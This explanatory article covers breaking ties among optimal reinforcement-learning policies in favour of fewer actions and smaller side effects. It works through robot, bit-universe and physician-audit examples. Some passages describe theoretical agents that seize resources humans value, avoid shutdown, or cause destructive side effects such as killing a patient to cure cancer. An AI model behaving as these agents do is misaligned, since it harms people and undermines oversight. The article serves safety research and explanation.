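# Breaking ties among optimal policies in favour of fewer actions and smaller side effects

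## Why a policy with the highest reward can still do needless things

In reinforcement learning and automated planning, two branches of artificial intelligence, a designer specifies a task through a reward, a number that the agent receives for certain outcomes. The agent then looks for the policy, or way of behaving, that collects the most reward. Often several policies tie. For example, a delivery robot may know two equally short routes to an office, but on one of them it will knock over a vase. After delivering the parcel, it may stand still or keep moving boxes around. If only the delivery earns reward, all of these policies score the same, even though some break the vase or move boxes needlessly.

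Tie-breaking adds the missing preference by having the agent choose, among the policies that earn the highest reward, the one that takes the fewest actions or has the smallest side effects. Stating this rule exactly requires a definition of the highest-reward policies, which the standard theory of sequential decisions provides.

### Rewards, policies and the optimal set

The usual model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward $r(s, a)$ for taking $a$ in $s$. "Markov" means these probabilities and rewards depend only on the current state and action. A *policy* $\pi$ gives the agent's action in each state, or a probability for each action.

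An agent that follows a policy receives a stream of rewards $R_1, R_2, R_3, \dots$, and the designer adds them up with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. The *value* of a policy in a state is the sum one expects when the agent starts there:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots\right]$$

The best value that any policy can reach from $s$ is $V^*(s)$. From it follows the worth of each single action, if the agent behaves as well as possible afterwards:

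$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s')$$

A *greedy action* in $s$ is an action $a$ that maximises $Q^*(s,a)$. An agent that takes a greedy action at every step does best in the long run, because $V^*$ already counts everything that can come later.

The *optimal set*, $\Pi^*$, contains every policy whose value equals $V^*(s)$ in every state. In a finite MDP with $\gamma$ below 1, a policy belongs to it exactly when it takes only greedy actions. The function $V^*$ is unique, but many policies can achieve it. If even one state has two greedy actions, the optimal set is infinite, because the agent can choose between them with any probabilities.

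Leike (2016) notes in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a thesis on a wider class of environments than MDPs, that there can be more than one optimal policy. Leike calls it an "argmax tie" when two actions both attain the optimal value, and writes that how the agent breaks such a tie "is irrelevant and can be arbitrary". This is correct as far as value is concerned, but the choice matters once somebody cares about something the value leaves out.

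In practice, some detail of the program decides between equally good actions. In NumPy, Python's standard numerical library, the function that finds the largest entry of a list returns the first one when several are equal, so an agent built on it takes whichever greedy action the programmer happened to list first. Other programs choose at random. When programmers do attend to ties, they usually do so for computational reasons. Policy iteration, a classic algorithm that alternates between evaluating a policy and switching to actions that look better, can run forever if it keeps switching between two equally good policies. Keeping the old action as long as it is still greedy makes the algorithm stop, but does not favour the policy with smaller side effects.

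### A robot with a parcel

Suppose a robot has to bring a parcel to a desk. It earns a reward of 1 for the action that completes the delivery and 0 for every other action, with a discount factor of 0.9. At the start it chooses one of three routes and cannot switch later. On route A, the robot takes three actions and knocks over a vase. Route B takes three actions and route C takes five, and neither disturbs anything. After the delivery, the robot can stop or keep shuffling boxes around the room for no reward or penalty.

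On routes A and B the rewards are 0, 0 and 1, so the value at the start is $0 + 0.9 \cdot 0 + 0.9^2 \cdot 1 = 0.81$. On route C the robot receives the reward of 1 on its fifth action, so the value at the start is $0.9^4 = 0.6561$. The robot's actions after the delivery add zero to either value.

| Route | After delivery | Value at the start | Vase | In the optimal set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stops | 0.81 | broken | yes |
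| A | shuffles boxes | 0.81 | broken | yes |
| B | stops | 0.81 | intact | yes |
| B | shuffles boxes | 0.81 | intact | yes |
| C | stops | 0.6561 | intact | no |
| C | shuffles boxes | 0.6561 | intact | no |

Four quite different ways of spending the afternoon tie for the highest reward. If route A comes first in the program's list of actions, a robot that picks the first action with the highest value breaks the vase every time. A robot that picks at random among the tied actions breaks it in half of its runs.

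Discounting rules out route C, the long way round. With $\gamma = 1$, every delivery would be worth 1 and route C would tie with the other two. But discounting only penalises delay while there is still a reward to collect. After the delivery, every future reward is zero with or without discounting, so the robot can shuffle boxes until its battery runs out without lowering its return.

The broken vase is a *side effect*: a change to the environment that is neither rewarded nor penalised. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) explains why rewards leave such gaps, using the example of a robot that has to move a box across a room. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the others. A designer who thinks of the vase can add a penalty for breaking it, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage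 the walls, and nobody can list every possible disruption beforehand.

Amodei and colleagues also give a reason to expect side effects to be bad on average. The present state of a room partly reflects what people want, so a change that nobody chose is more likely to spoil something than to improve it. But they grant that the robot need not avoid a side effect everyone likes. If two routes earned equal reward and the robot happened to sweep up some litter on one of them, a rule that favours less change would send it down the other.

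Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, use the narrower term "negative side effects" for undesired effects that are missing from the agent's model. In their example, a robot that must push a box to its destination as quickly as possible pushes it over a rug and dirties the rug, because the designers overlooked the rug when they built the model. They point out that a policy that is optimal for the assigned task can do this, since it optimises only the task.

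Their case shows that the parcel example relies on an unstated assumption. The robot can rank route B above route A only if the state in its model records whether the vase is standing, even if the reward doesn't depend on the vase. If the model leaves out the vase, both routes take three actions and have the same modelled effects, so a preference for less change can't choose between them.

### Two wishes and one rule

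Someone watching this robot could complain that the boxes are a waste of effort and that the vase is a loss. These complaints need separate definitions, even though both could be described as the robot doing too much.

An action is *redundant* if removing it and keeping the rest loses no reward. Moving a box after the delivery is therefore redundant. None of the three actions on route A is redundant, because the parcel never arrives if any one of them is removed. So a robot that avoids all redundant actions will stop after the delivery, but it may still have broken the vase. A small penalty for each action, say 0.001, would also stop the robot from moving boxes after the delivery, but it would leave routes A and B tied because each takes three actions.

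A preference for less change has the opposite problem, because it can miss needless actions. It requires a *baseline*, which is a state or course of events to compare the result with, and a measure of the distance from it. If the baseline is a room the robot never entered, the broken vase counts as a change. But if the robot spends hours moving boxes and puts each one back where it was, a measure based only on the room's final state gives no penalty for the pointless work. That work still uses energy and causes wear. It also gives the robot many more chances to run into something the model leaves out, so actions that change nothing in the model may still change something in the real room.

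The wish for fewer actions can conflict with the wish for smaller side effects. In a version of the task where the robot must open a door to reach the desk, closing the door afterwards earns no reward. A robot that avoids redundant actions would therefore leave it open, while one that prefers less change would go back and close it. Anyone who wants both has to decide which takes priority.

In the original example no such decision is necessary. The wish for fewer needless actions removes the two policies that shuffle boxes, the wish for less change removes the two that break the vase, and only route B followed by stopping survives. Both wishes have the same mathematical form. Let $D(\pi)$ be a number for whatever one would like to have less of, such as the expected count of redundant actions, or an *impact measure*, a number for how far the policy moves the environment from the baseline. The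 rule is to choose

$$\pi \in \arg\min_{\pi' \in \Pi^*} D(\pi')$$

that is, a policy in the optimal set for which $D$ is smallest. This is a *lexicographic choice*, after the way a dictionary sorts words: the second letter matters only between words that share the first. If two policies tie on $D$ as well, a third criterion can separate them, or the program can go back to picking arbitrarily.

The tie-breaking rule chooses only among policies that already earn the highest reward, so the robot gives up no reward and nobody has to decide how to weigh a broken vase against a delivery. For the same reason, the rule can't prevent a side effect that every optimal policy shares. If route B is closed for repairs, the robot must choose between a reward of 0.81 with a broken vase and 0.6561 without, so only route A is optimal. Minimising $D$ over the remaining optimal policies still makes the robot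 stop after the delivery, but it breaks the vase whatever measure of change is used for $D$.

### Where the concern with low impact came from

Research on side effects grew out of concern about far larger harms than a broken vase. *The mathematics of reduced impact* (Armstrong, 2012) considers a superintelligent machine whose goal is to make paperclips and which would fill the universe with them if left to itself. The paper proposes measuring how different the world would be if the machine had never existed, and making the machine keep that difference small.

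The post sketches a way to define the comparison. The machine's program passes through a wire, and a chance event may erase it on the way. The penalty is the difference between the futures expected if the program gets through and those expected if it does not. The machine's utility rises with each paperclip up to a thousand and stays constant after that.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, express the proposal as $U = u - \mu R$, where $u$ is the ordinary goal, $R$ is the penalty for impact, and $\mu$ sets the penalty's weight. Their examples show how little a plainly worded goal excludes. A machine told to filter spam from an account could shut down the whole internet, and one told to cure a patient's cancer could kill the patient, since that would also kill the cancer cells. They hope that, with the penalty, the spam-filtering machine would filter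 a few more messages and otherwise leave things alone.

A subtracted penalty differs from a tie-break because it lets the machine trade some of $u$ for a smaller $R$. But the ceiling makes the two similar, since all plans that are certain to produce a thousand paperclips have the same $u$, and the penalty alone decides among them. Without that certainty, the plans may not be tied. A plan that raises the chance of the thousandth paperclip by one part in a billion, perhaps by seizing a second factory as a reserve, has a slightly higher $u$ than the modest plan, so a strict tie-break would choose it.

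Amodei and colleagues, who credit Armstrong with an earlier informal discussion of "low impact agents", applied the question to ordinary machine learning. They argued that a designer who writes "perform task X" usually means something closer to performing X while avoiding side effects as far as possible. One remedy they list is to give the agent a preference for reaching its goal with minimal side effects, but they say the difficulty is formalising "change to the environment". In *Low-impact agency* (2023), a review of the work that followed, Naiff and Goel describe that work as concerned with the "do nothing else" part of a request to an agent.

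*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes a robot whose most effective way to move a box is to knock over a vase in its path. Tie-breaking would not protect the vase, because policies that spare it earn less reward and so are not optimal. The paper warns that an agent may cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage" on its task, and an advantage of any size leaves only the damaging policies in the optimal set.

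## When several policies tie for best

How much tie-breaking can achieve depends on how often policies tie. Ties are common because designers do not draw the reward for each action at random from a continuous range. If they did, policies that behave differently would almost never tie.

### Why random rewards almost never produce ties

Let $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the discounted number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. This is an expected count in which an action at the first step counts as 1, at the second step as $\gamma$, at the third as $\gamma^2$, and so on. The value of the policy at the start is then

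$$V^{\pi} = \sum_{s,a} d^{\pi}(s,a)\, r(s,a)$$

The counts depend on the policy and the environment but not on the rewards. Value is therefore linear in the rewards, because it is the sum of the rewards, each multiplied by a fixed number. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses this form, with rewards attached to states instead of actions.

Two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ tie when

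$$\sum_{s,a} \left(d^{\pi}(s,a) - d^{\pi'}(s,a)\right) r(s,a) = 0$$

If two policies have different visit counts, they tie only when the rewards satisfy a particular linear equation. The solutions form a hyperplane, which has no volume, like a flat sheet in a room, so rewards drawn from a continuous distribution have probability zero of landing on it. A finite environment has finitely many deterministic policies and therefore finitely many of these hyperplanes, which together still have no volume. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), contains the resulting lemma that, at any fixed discount factor between 0 and 1, almost every reward function has just one optimal set of visit counts from each state.

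In the parcel example, let the three actions on route A earn $x_1, x_2, x_3$ and those on route B earn $y_1, y_2, y_3$. The routes tie when

$$x_1 + 0.9\,x_2 + 0.81\,x_3 = y_1 + 0.9\,y_2 + 0.81\,y_3$$

If both routes give rewards of 0, 0 and 1, each is worth 0.81. If the first action on route A earned 0.001 instead of 0, perhaps because the floor there is slightly smoother, route A would be worth 0.811. It would then be the only optimal route, and the robot would break the vase on every run.

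*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) holds the reward fixed and varies the environment, drawing all the transition probabilities at random so that every possible environment is equally likely. It proves that for any reward that is not the same in every state, almost every environment has exactly one optimal deterministic policy. With $n$ states and $m$ actions there are $m^n$ such policies, and each is the sole optimum in an equal share of environments, because swapping the effects of two actions turns an environment where one policy is optimal into one where another is. Learning which policy is optimal therefore gives $n \log m$ bits of information about the environment, or 20 bits for ten states and four actions.

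This result doesn't rule out ties in most environments that people build by hand, because some transitions in them are impossible. In almost all of these random environments, every action has some chance of leading to every state. Environments with impossible transitions belong to the exceptional set with zero volume, where the theorem leaves ties possible. The parcel robot's environment is one example, since the robot can never reach route A once it has chosen route B.

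A designer can also remove ties on purpose. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that any deterministic policy is the only optimal one under some reward. One such reward gives 0 for each action the policy takes and −1 for every other action. This would keep the robot on route B without any tie-breaking. But to write such a reward, the designer must already know the right action in every state, which leaves nothing for the robot to work out.

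### Why hand-written rewards do produce them

A typical hand-written reward is a few round numbers and many zeros. The parcel reward, for example, has a single 1, so any two policies that complete the delivery at the same step with the same probability tie, however much they differ on the way. The argument about random rewards doesn't apply here because the designer chose the zeros rather than drawing them from a continuous distribution.

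Ties can also arise after the agent reaches its goal. Turner's thesis notes that every set of visit counts is optimal under a constant reward. This is why the parcel robot could shuffle boxes after the delivery without losing any reward.

The ties that are hardest to break come from parts of the world that do not affect the reward. Suppose the robot can travel along route B at the same speed with its arm folded or stretched out, and the stretched arm knocks a picture off the wall. The reward depends only on where the parcel is, so the two ways of travelling tie. They would still tie if a designer doubled the reward for delivery, added a bonus for speed or penalised a dropped parcel. Geometrically, every reward that depends only on the parcel lies in the hyperplane of rewards for which these two policies tie, so a reward drawn at random from that family gives a tie with probability one.

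Ties also tend to come in groups. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* reports that in one small environment with four deterministic policies, any reward that gives three of them the same value also gives the fourth that value. The same is true of the parcel example with only routes A and B. If stopping and shuffling boxes tie after route A, and the two routes tie when the robot stops afterwards, then route B followed by shuffling must tie with the rest. Ten independent choices between two equally rewarded options would give $2^{10} = 1024$ tied policies.

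A part of the world that the reward leaves out can still affect which policy is best if it contains something useful for the task. The tie then disappears, even though the reward has not changed.

### A universe of regions and resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) modelled this situation in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* to test the suggestion that a powerful machine with no interest in people would leave them alone.

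In this model, the universe consists of $n$ regions. Region $i$ is in some state $s_i$, and at each time step the agent picks an action for every region, which determines that region's next state. The agent also has a pool of resources. At each step it allocates separate portions of the pool to the regions, and the portion a region receives determines which actions are possible there. Each action returns a set of resources, which may be larger or smaller than the portion that went in. The next pool contains the returned resources and any the agent did not allocate. A resource can be fuel or matter, but it can also be a machine that certain actions require, or the means of travelling to a region that was previously out of reach.

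The agent's utility is a sum over the regions, $U(s) = \sum_i U_i(s_i)$, and depends only on the final state. A strategy is a complete plan of actions and allocations, and the agent carries out one with the highest utility. Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that there may be many such strategies. They deliberately leave open which one the agent picks and study the whole optimal set.

They call an action *null* if it produces no new resources, meaning that every resource it returns was already among those put in. A null action usually means doing nothing, but under their definition smashing a window for no gain is null, while quietly picking up a coin is not. Their theorems are therefore about taking resources from a region, and they cover damage only when the taking causes it.

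The agent is *indifferent* to region $i$ if $U_i$ has the same value in every state of that region. Its actions there can then serve only its aims in other regions.

A *cheap lunch* in a region is a plan for that region in which every action returns at least the resources it used and at least one action yields something new. A cheap lunch may need some resources to start, and a *free lunch* is one that needs none. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give solar panels as an example of a cheap lunch, since panels take energy to make and later return it. Their formal definition is stricter than this example, because it requires every step to return what it used. A cheap lunch is *compatible* with a strategy if it uses only resources that the strategy leaves unallocated or assigns to the same region.

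### When taking resources is optional and when it is unavoidable

**Theorem 1.** *If the agent is indifferent to a region, and some optimal strategy has a compatible cheap lunch there, then some optimal strategy takes a non-null action in that region.*

The proof starts with the optimal strategy. If that strategy already takes a non-null action in the region, the claim holds. Otherwise, replacing its null actions there with the cheap lunch, and changing nothing else, gives a new strategy. The null actions returned no more resources than went into them, while the cheap lunch always returns at least as much as it used. The agent's pool is therefore never smaller at any step than under the original strategy, so every other region can still receive its planned allocation and end in the same state. Since the agent is indifferent to what happens in this region, the new strategy has the same utility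 and is also optimal.

A free lunch is compatible with every strategy. If one exists, the conclusion therefore follows from indifference alone, whatever else the agent values.

**Theorem 2.** *Let $u$ be the highest utility the agent can get from all the other regions without resources from region $i$. Suppose a compatible cheap lunch in region $i$ supplies the resources for a plan $b$ that gets more than $u$ from the other regions. If the agent is indifferent to region $i$, then every optimal strategy takes a non-null action there.*

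Let $c$ be the constant utility of region $i$. A strategy with only null actions in that region gets at most $u + c$, because it has no outside resources to use in the other regions. Combining the cheap lunch with plan $b$ gets $U(b) + c$, which is larger, so every optimal strategy takes resources from region $i$.

Whether tie-breaking can help depends on the difference between the theorems. Suppose a robot has enough charge to deliver ten parcels, and a smoke alarm in the next room contains another battery that the robot can fetch without penalty. The robot gets a reward of 1 for each parcel delivered by the end of the day, and no reward or penalty for what happens in the next room.

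If ten parcels are waiting, the robot can earn 10 with or without the extra battery. By Theorem 1, some optimal strategy dismantles the smoke alarm, so a robot that picks arbitrarily among the tied strategies may dismantle it. A rule that selects the optimal strategy with the fewest non-null actions in the next room leaves the alarm intact.

With eleven parcels waiting, the robot earns 10 if it leaves the battery and 11 if it takes it. Theorem 2 now applies. Every optimal policy dismantles the alarm, so no way of ranking them can keep the alarm intact. The robot would have to accept less than the highest reward, which has its own drawbacks.

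Benson-Tilsen and Soares then relax the assumption of indifference. Let $\Delta_i$ be the difference between the best and the worst utility that region $i$ can have. The conclusion of Theorem 2 still holds if $U(b) > u + \Delta_i$ (**Theorem 3**), because the gain elsewhere is then larger than the loss in region $i$, even if taking the resources leaves the region in its worst state and refraining would have left it in its best.

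In the parcel case, a reward of 0.5 for a working smoke alarm does not protect the alarm, because taking its battery is worth 11 and leaving it is worth only 10.5. A reward of 2 does protect the alarm, because leaving the battery is then worth 12. But if thirteen parcels are waiting and the battery has enough charge for the last three, taking it is worth 13 and the alarm is again unprotected. A fixed reward for something the designer wants to protect works only if the reward is larger than the task's gain from sacrificing it.

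### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a toy world in which each region is a row of $m$ cells. Each cell contains a 0, a 1 or an X, where X stands for disorder. At each step, in each region, the agent can burn one bit, which permanently turns a 0 or a 1 into an X and yields one unit of energy, or it can spend a unit of energy to change one 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Its utility is the number of 1s at the end, with each region's count multiplied by a weight $w_i$.

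If the weight of region $h$ is zero, the other weights are positive, and the other regions contain at least $m$ zeros at the start, then every optimal strategy burns all the bits in $h$, or all but one. The proof shows that any strategy leaving two or more bits in $h$ unburned can be improved. If a 0 remains in another region, the agent can burn one of the surviving bits in $h$ and use the energy to turn that 0 into a 1. If no 0 remains elsewhere, the agent must have burned at least one bit outside $h$, because $h$ supplied at most $m-2$ units of energy and there were at least $m$ zeros to burn or turn into 1s. The agent could have burned a survivor in $h$ instead of that bit and, if that bit is a 0, burned another survivor to turn it into a 1.

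To see how much a tie-break can save, suppose there are three regions of three bits each. Region $h$ has weight 0, while the other two each have weight 1 and together contain four 0s and two 1s.

| Bits burned in $h$ | Largest possible gain in 1s elsewhere | Optimal? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | yes |
| 2 | 3 | yes |
| 1 | 2 | no |
| 0 | 2 | no |

An agent that burns only two bits in $h$ can also burn one of the four 0s outside it. It then has three units of energy for the three remaining 0s, so it gains as many 1s as an agent that burns everything in $h$. An agent that breaks ties in favour of less interference picks this strategy and saves one of the three bits in $h$. In a region of a million bits, it would still save at most one, because every optimal strategy burns all the others.

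Giving region $h$ a positive weight doesn't make the agent leave it alone either. If two 0s remained in $h$ at the end, the agent could burn one and use the energy to turn the other into a 1. So an optimal strategy leaves at most one 0 there and turns every other 0 into a 1 or an X. It may also burn 1s in $h$ to improve regions with higher weights. Benson-Tilsen and Soares ask the reader to imagine that people live in $h$ and have their own wishes about its state. A row of 1s and Xs is unlikely to satisfy those wishes.

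### How far the model reaches

The agent in this model knows exactly what each action will do and finds the best plan without effort. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that real algorithms must rely on approximations, and that the model cannot show which plans a limited system would find. The model also treats regions as separate except for the exchange of resources, although physical space has no such boundaries, and places the agent outside the world it acts on.

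Whether Theorem 2 applies to a real region depends on whether an agent would gain more resources there than it would use in taking them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think it probably would on the Earth's surface. They cite an estimate that each square metre of land receives about $10^7$ joules of sunlight per day, and that the plants and animals on an average square metre store around $10^8$ joules of chemical energy. They add that richer sources in space would not by themselves give an agent reason to leave the Earth alone, because it could use both.

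Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds the theorems unsurprising because an agent that does not care about people will not treat them well. He also objects that the designers set the weights and could give region $h$ a large one, which would draw in resources from elsewhere. This is a fair point about the Bit Universe, but a large weight on $h$ gives people there what they want only if the agent is rewarded for the right states.

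Thorstad also mentions bounded utility as a way to make harmful trade-offs less attractive. A cap of ten rewarded deliveries, like Armstrong's limit of a thousand paperclips, would restore the tie between taking the battery and leaving it. A utility that approaches its bound without reaching it would not restore the tie, because one more battery would still raise it slightly.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) obtains a similar division without using regions or resource rules. His agent chooses between two positions, each giving access to a set of lotteries, or probability distributions over final outcomes. If one set contains the other, the larger set is never worse. It is strictly better for some goals, but the two positions tie when the best lottery is already in the smaller set.

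Tarsney lets the agent break such ties at random, so an agent with randomly chosen goals takes the larger set more than half the time. If the agent instead broke ties in favour of the smaller set, it would decline every power it had no use for and still take any power that raised its expected utility. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, almost every agent strictly prefers the larger set and so has no tie to break.

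These ties can have positive probability even though Tarsney's random goals come from a continuous range, because the tied plans lead to the same distribution over outcomes. One plan differs only in acquiring an ability that it never uses, which doesn't affect the utility.

### Do optimal policies tend to spare the vase?

If most rewards favoured leaving things intact, careful tie-breaking would matter less. Turner and colleagues suggested something similar about a robot in a room with a vase.

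They define "most" by considering all the ways of reassigning a reward function's values to the states. One action tends to be optimal over another if, for every reward function, at least as many of these reassignments favour the first action as favour the second. An action counts as optimal if at least one optimal policy takes it, so when two actions tie, both count as optimal and the reassignment favours neither.

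Turner and colleagues prove that action $a$ tends to be optimal over action $a'$ if the futures open to the agent after $a$ include a copy of those open after $a'$, with the same structure but different states, and the agent cannot come back and choose again. This is because whenever a reward favours $a'$, swapping the corresponding states gives a reward that favours $a$. They apply this to the vase and conclude that, because an agent that breaks it loses options, optimal policies should tend not to break it immediately.

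A simple version has four states. From the start, the robot either breaks the vase, which leaves it with shards permanently, or spares it. A spared vase can stay on the shelf, hold flowers from the next step onwards, or be broken later. A single state has a reward of 1, the rest have a reward of 0, and the discount factor is below 1.

| State with the reward | Best first action |
|---|---|
| Start | tie |
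| Vase on the shelf | spare |
| Vase with flowers | spare |
| Shards | break |

Sparing the vase wins by two to one, but the two actions tie in the first row because the robot collects that reward whatever it does next.

In an online discussion of the paper, a critic replied that for any reward that does not depend on the vase, optimal policies do not avoid breaking it. The critic also argued that rewards favouring an intact vase are no more common than rewards favouring a broken one. Swapping "intact" and "broken" in the description of every state turns each reward of the first kind into one of the second, and leaves rewards that ignore the vase unchanged.

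Turner answered that the claim was about breaking the vase immediately. An agent with an intact vase can still break it later, but an agent with shards cannot restore it, so swapping the two labels changes which state can lead to the other. He accepted that agents might tend to break the vase eventually, depending on how finely the model divides up the final states, and concluded that both sides had a correct point. An earlier version of the paper said that optimal policies tend to avoid breaking the vase, and the later version added the word "immediately".

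The number of states a modeller uses for the shards can even reverse the result for the first action, with no change to the room or the vase. Suppose the robot can leave the shards as they fall or sweep them into any of nine other patterns, and the modeller counts each arrangement as a separate state. A reward in any of these ten states favours breaking the vase at once, because the robot gets there a step sooner. Only two states still favour sparing it. Turner and colleagues' proof no longer applies, because the futures after sparing the vase do not include a copy, with the same timing, of all the futures after breaking it.

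The same theory applies to whether a robot will stop when it has finished. Turner and colleagues consider an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited time. They prove that, for any given state, most reward functions make it optimal not to stay there for ever, as long as the agent can reach other states where it could stay. They conclude that such agents tend to avoid being shut down. The parcel robot loses no reward by stopping, but only because every later reward is zero.

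Thorstad objects that results of this kind assume almost nothing about the people who design the agent, when what matters in practice is what will happen under the rewards they choose. The objection is especially strong in the vase example. A designer who forgets about the vase writes a reward that does not depend on it, and if both routes take equally long, they tie under that reward. We cannot predict what the robot will then do by counting over shuffled rewards, because both actions are optimal. Attainable utility preservation, an impact measure that Turner helped to develop, penalises the agent for losing options, which can give it a reason to keep the vase intact even when its task does not.

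## Optimal strategies without redundant actions

The parcel robot that shuffles boxes after its delivery follows an optimal policy, so excluding it requires a stricter definition of optimal. The most direct refinement comes from *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011), which was written to help auditors check compliance with rules such as those in HIPAA, the US law on medical privacy. HIPAA lets hospital staff use a patient's record only for certain purposes, such as treatment.

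A log can show an auditor that a physician sent a record to an outside clinic, but not why. Tschantz and colleagues propose comparing the log with the behaviour of an imaginary physician who cares only about treatment. The auditor builds an MDP in which the reward measures how well each action serves treatment, then finds every optimal strategy. If none of these strategies could have produced the log, the real physician had some other purpose.

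This comparison is too lenient if it uses the ordinary optimal set. Once the physician has diagnosed the patient, no further reward is available, so an imaginary physician who kept sending out the record would still be optimal. Tschantz and colleagues therefore excluded actions that neither raise nor lower the reward.

Their informal test for redundancy, already applied to the parcel robot, is to remove the action and keep the rest. They took the idea from the philosopher John Mackie's work on causation and preferred it to asking whether an action is necessary. Suppose a physician needs an opinion from one of two specialists. Neither referral is necessary, because the other specialist would do. But once the physician has picked one, removing that referral leaves no diagnosis, so it isn't redundant.

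### The refined optimal set

An agent can leave out an action only if it has some way of doing nothing, so Tschantz and colleagues add a null action, $N$, which earns no reward and leaves the state unchanged. They consider only policies that always take the same action in the same state, which they call *strategies*. An agent that chooses $N$ stays in the same state, so it chooses $N$ at every later step and never resumes acting. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's null action, by contrast, can change a region as long as it yields no new resources.

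An *execution* is the infinite record $[q_1, a_1, q_2, a_2, \dots]$ of the states the agent passes through and the actions it takes. Its *active part* is everything before the first $N$, or the whole record if the agent never stops. One execution is a *proper sub-execution* of another if its active part can be obtained by deleting one or more entries from the other's active part without reordering the rest. An execution that never stops doesn't count as a proper sub-execution of anything.

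One strategy may produce a shorter record than another just by chance, so Tschantz and colleagues hold chance fixed when they compare strategies. A *contingency* $\kappa$ fixes in advance which state follows the $i$-th time the agent takes action $a$ in state $q$, for every $q$, $a$ and $i$. Given a starting state and a contingency, each strategy produces exactly one execution.

Strategy $\sigma'$ is leaner than $\sigma$, written $\sigma' \prec \sigma$, if two conditions hold. For every starting state and every possible contingency, the execution of $\sigma'$ must equal that of $\sigma$ or be a proper sub-execution of it. For at least one starting state and contingency, it must be a proper sub-execution. If $\mathrm{opt}$ is the set of optimal strategies, the refined set is

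$$\mathrm{opt}^* = \{\sigma \in \mathrm{opt} : \text{no } \sigma' \in \mathrm{opt} \text{ satisfies } \sigma' \prec \sigma\}$$

**Theorem 1.** *The set* $\mathrm{opt}^*$ *is never empty.*

The proof is by contradiction. If every optimal strategy had a leaner optimal one, one could keep moving to leaner strategies forever. But a finite model has finitely many strategies, so this chain would eventually repeat one. Since the order is transitive, that strategy would be leaner than itself, which is impossible.

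Comparing executions one by one would be impractical, and Tschantz and colleagues prove a shortcut. They call an action *useless* in a state if it isn't $N$ and no strategy can make its expected total reward positive. This is the case exactly when

$$a \neq N \quad \text{and} \quad Q^*(q,a) \le 0$$

Stopping is worth exactly zero, so an agent can always replace a useless action with $N$ and lose nothing.

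A year later Tschantz, Datta and Wing, in *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*, reduced the audit to a few simple checks. Each action in the log must be possible in the model, be greedy, and either be the null action $N$ or have a positive $Q^*$. Because $N$ is always available, $V^*$ is never below zero. If $V^*(q)$ is positive, stopping would lose reward and every greedy action passes; if it is zero, only $N$ passes. The refined set therefore consists of the strategies that take greedy actions while $V^*$ is positive and then stop.

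This description fits the 2012 definition exactly, but not the 2011 one, which allowed entries to be deleted from anywhere in the active part rather than only from its end. The two versions differ when an early action's reward exactly offsets the loss from the delay it causes. Suppose a robot at the desk can hand over the parcel at once for a reward of 1, or first play a chime for 0.1 and hand it over one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the second option is worth $0.1 + 0.9 \cdot 1 = 1$, so they tie. If no effect of the chime remains after the delivery, the 2011 definition excludes the second option, because deleting the chime gives the first, which is also optimal. Yet the chime has a $Q^*$ of 1, so it passes the test for useless actions. The 2012 definition keeps both strategies in the set.

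### A physician with an X-ray

Both papers work through the same example. A physician takes an X-ray, and with probability 0.9 it is clear enough for an immediate diagnosis. With probability 0.1 it is unclear, and the physician has to send it to a private practice that the physician owns. The practice's test leads to a diagnosis with probability 0.8. A diagnosis earns a reward of 12, and every other action earns 0.

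Strategy $\sigma_1$ diagnoses from a clear X-ray, sends an unclear one to the practice, and stops when the case is closed. Strategy $\sigma_2$ is the same, except that it sends a clear X-ray to the practice before the diagnosis. Strategy $\sigma_3$ follows $\sigma_1$ until the case is closed, then keeps sending the record forever.

Under $\sigma_1$, the physician makes a diagnosis on the second action with probability 0.9, or on the third with probability $0.1 \cdot 0.8 = 0.08$. Its value at the start is

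$$12\,(0.9\,\gamma + 0.08\,\gamma^2) = 10.8\,\gamma + 0.96\,\gamma^2$$

Under $\sigma_2$ every diagnosis comes on the third action, so the value is $11.76\,\gamma^2$. Tschantz and colleagues do not specify $\gamma$; the values below use $\gamma = 0.9$.

| Strategy | With a clear X-ray | After the case is closed | Value | In opt? | In opt*? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\sigma_1$ | diagnoses | stops | 10.50 | yes | yes |
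| $\sigma_2$ | sends, then diagnoses | stops | 9.53 | no | no |
| $\sigma_3$ | diagnoses | keeps sending | 10.50 | yes | no |

Discounting already rules out $\sigma_2$, because the needless referral delays the reward. It does not rule out $\sigma_3$, whose extra referrals come when no reward is left to delay. Only the refinement rules out $\sigma_3$. Sending the record after the case is closed has a $Q^*$ of 0, so it is useless, and $\sigma_1$ is leaner.

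An action can pass the test and still fail. In 2 per cent of cases the X-ray is unclear and the practice finds nothing either. The referral still belongs to $\sigma_1$ because it was the best attempt at a diagnosis.

If a log shows that the physician sent out a clear X-ray, the auditor can conclude that treatment was not the only purpose. If the X-ray was unclear, the log fits $\sigma_1$, but the physician may still have wanted the fee. Tschantz and colleagues give the example of a physician who cares only about profit and earns 9 for sending either kind of X-ray. They state that $\sigma_1$ is in the refined set for this reward too.

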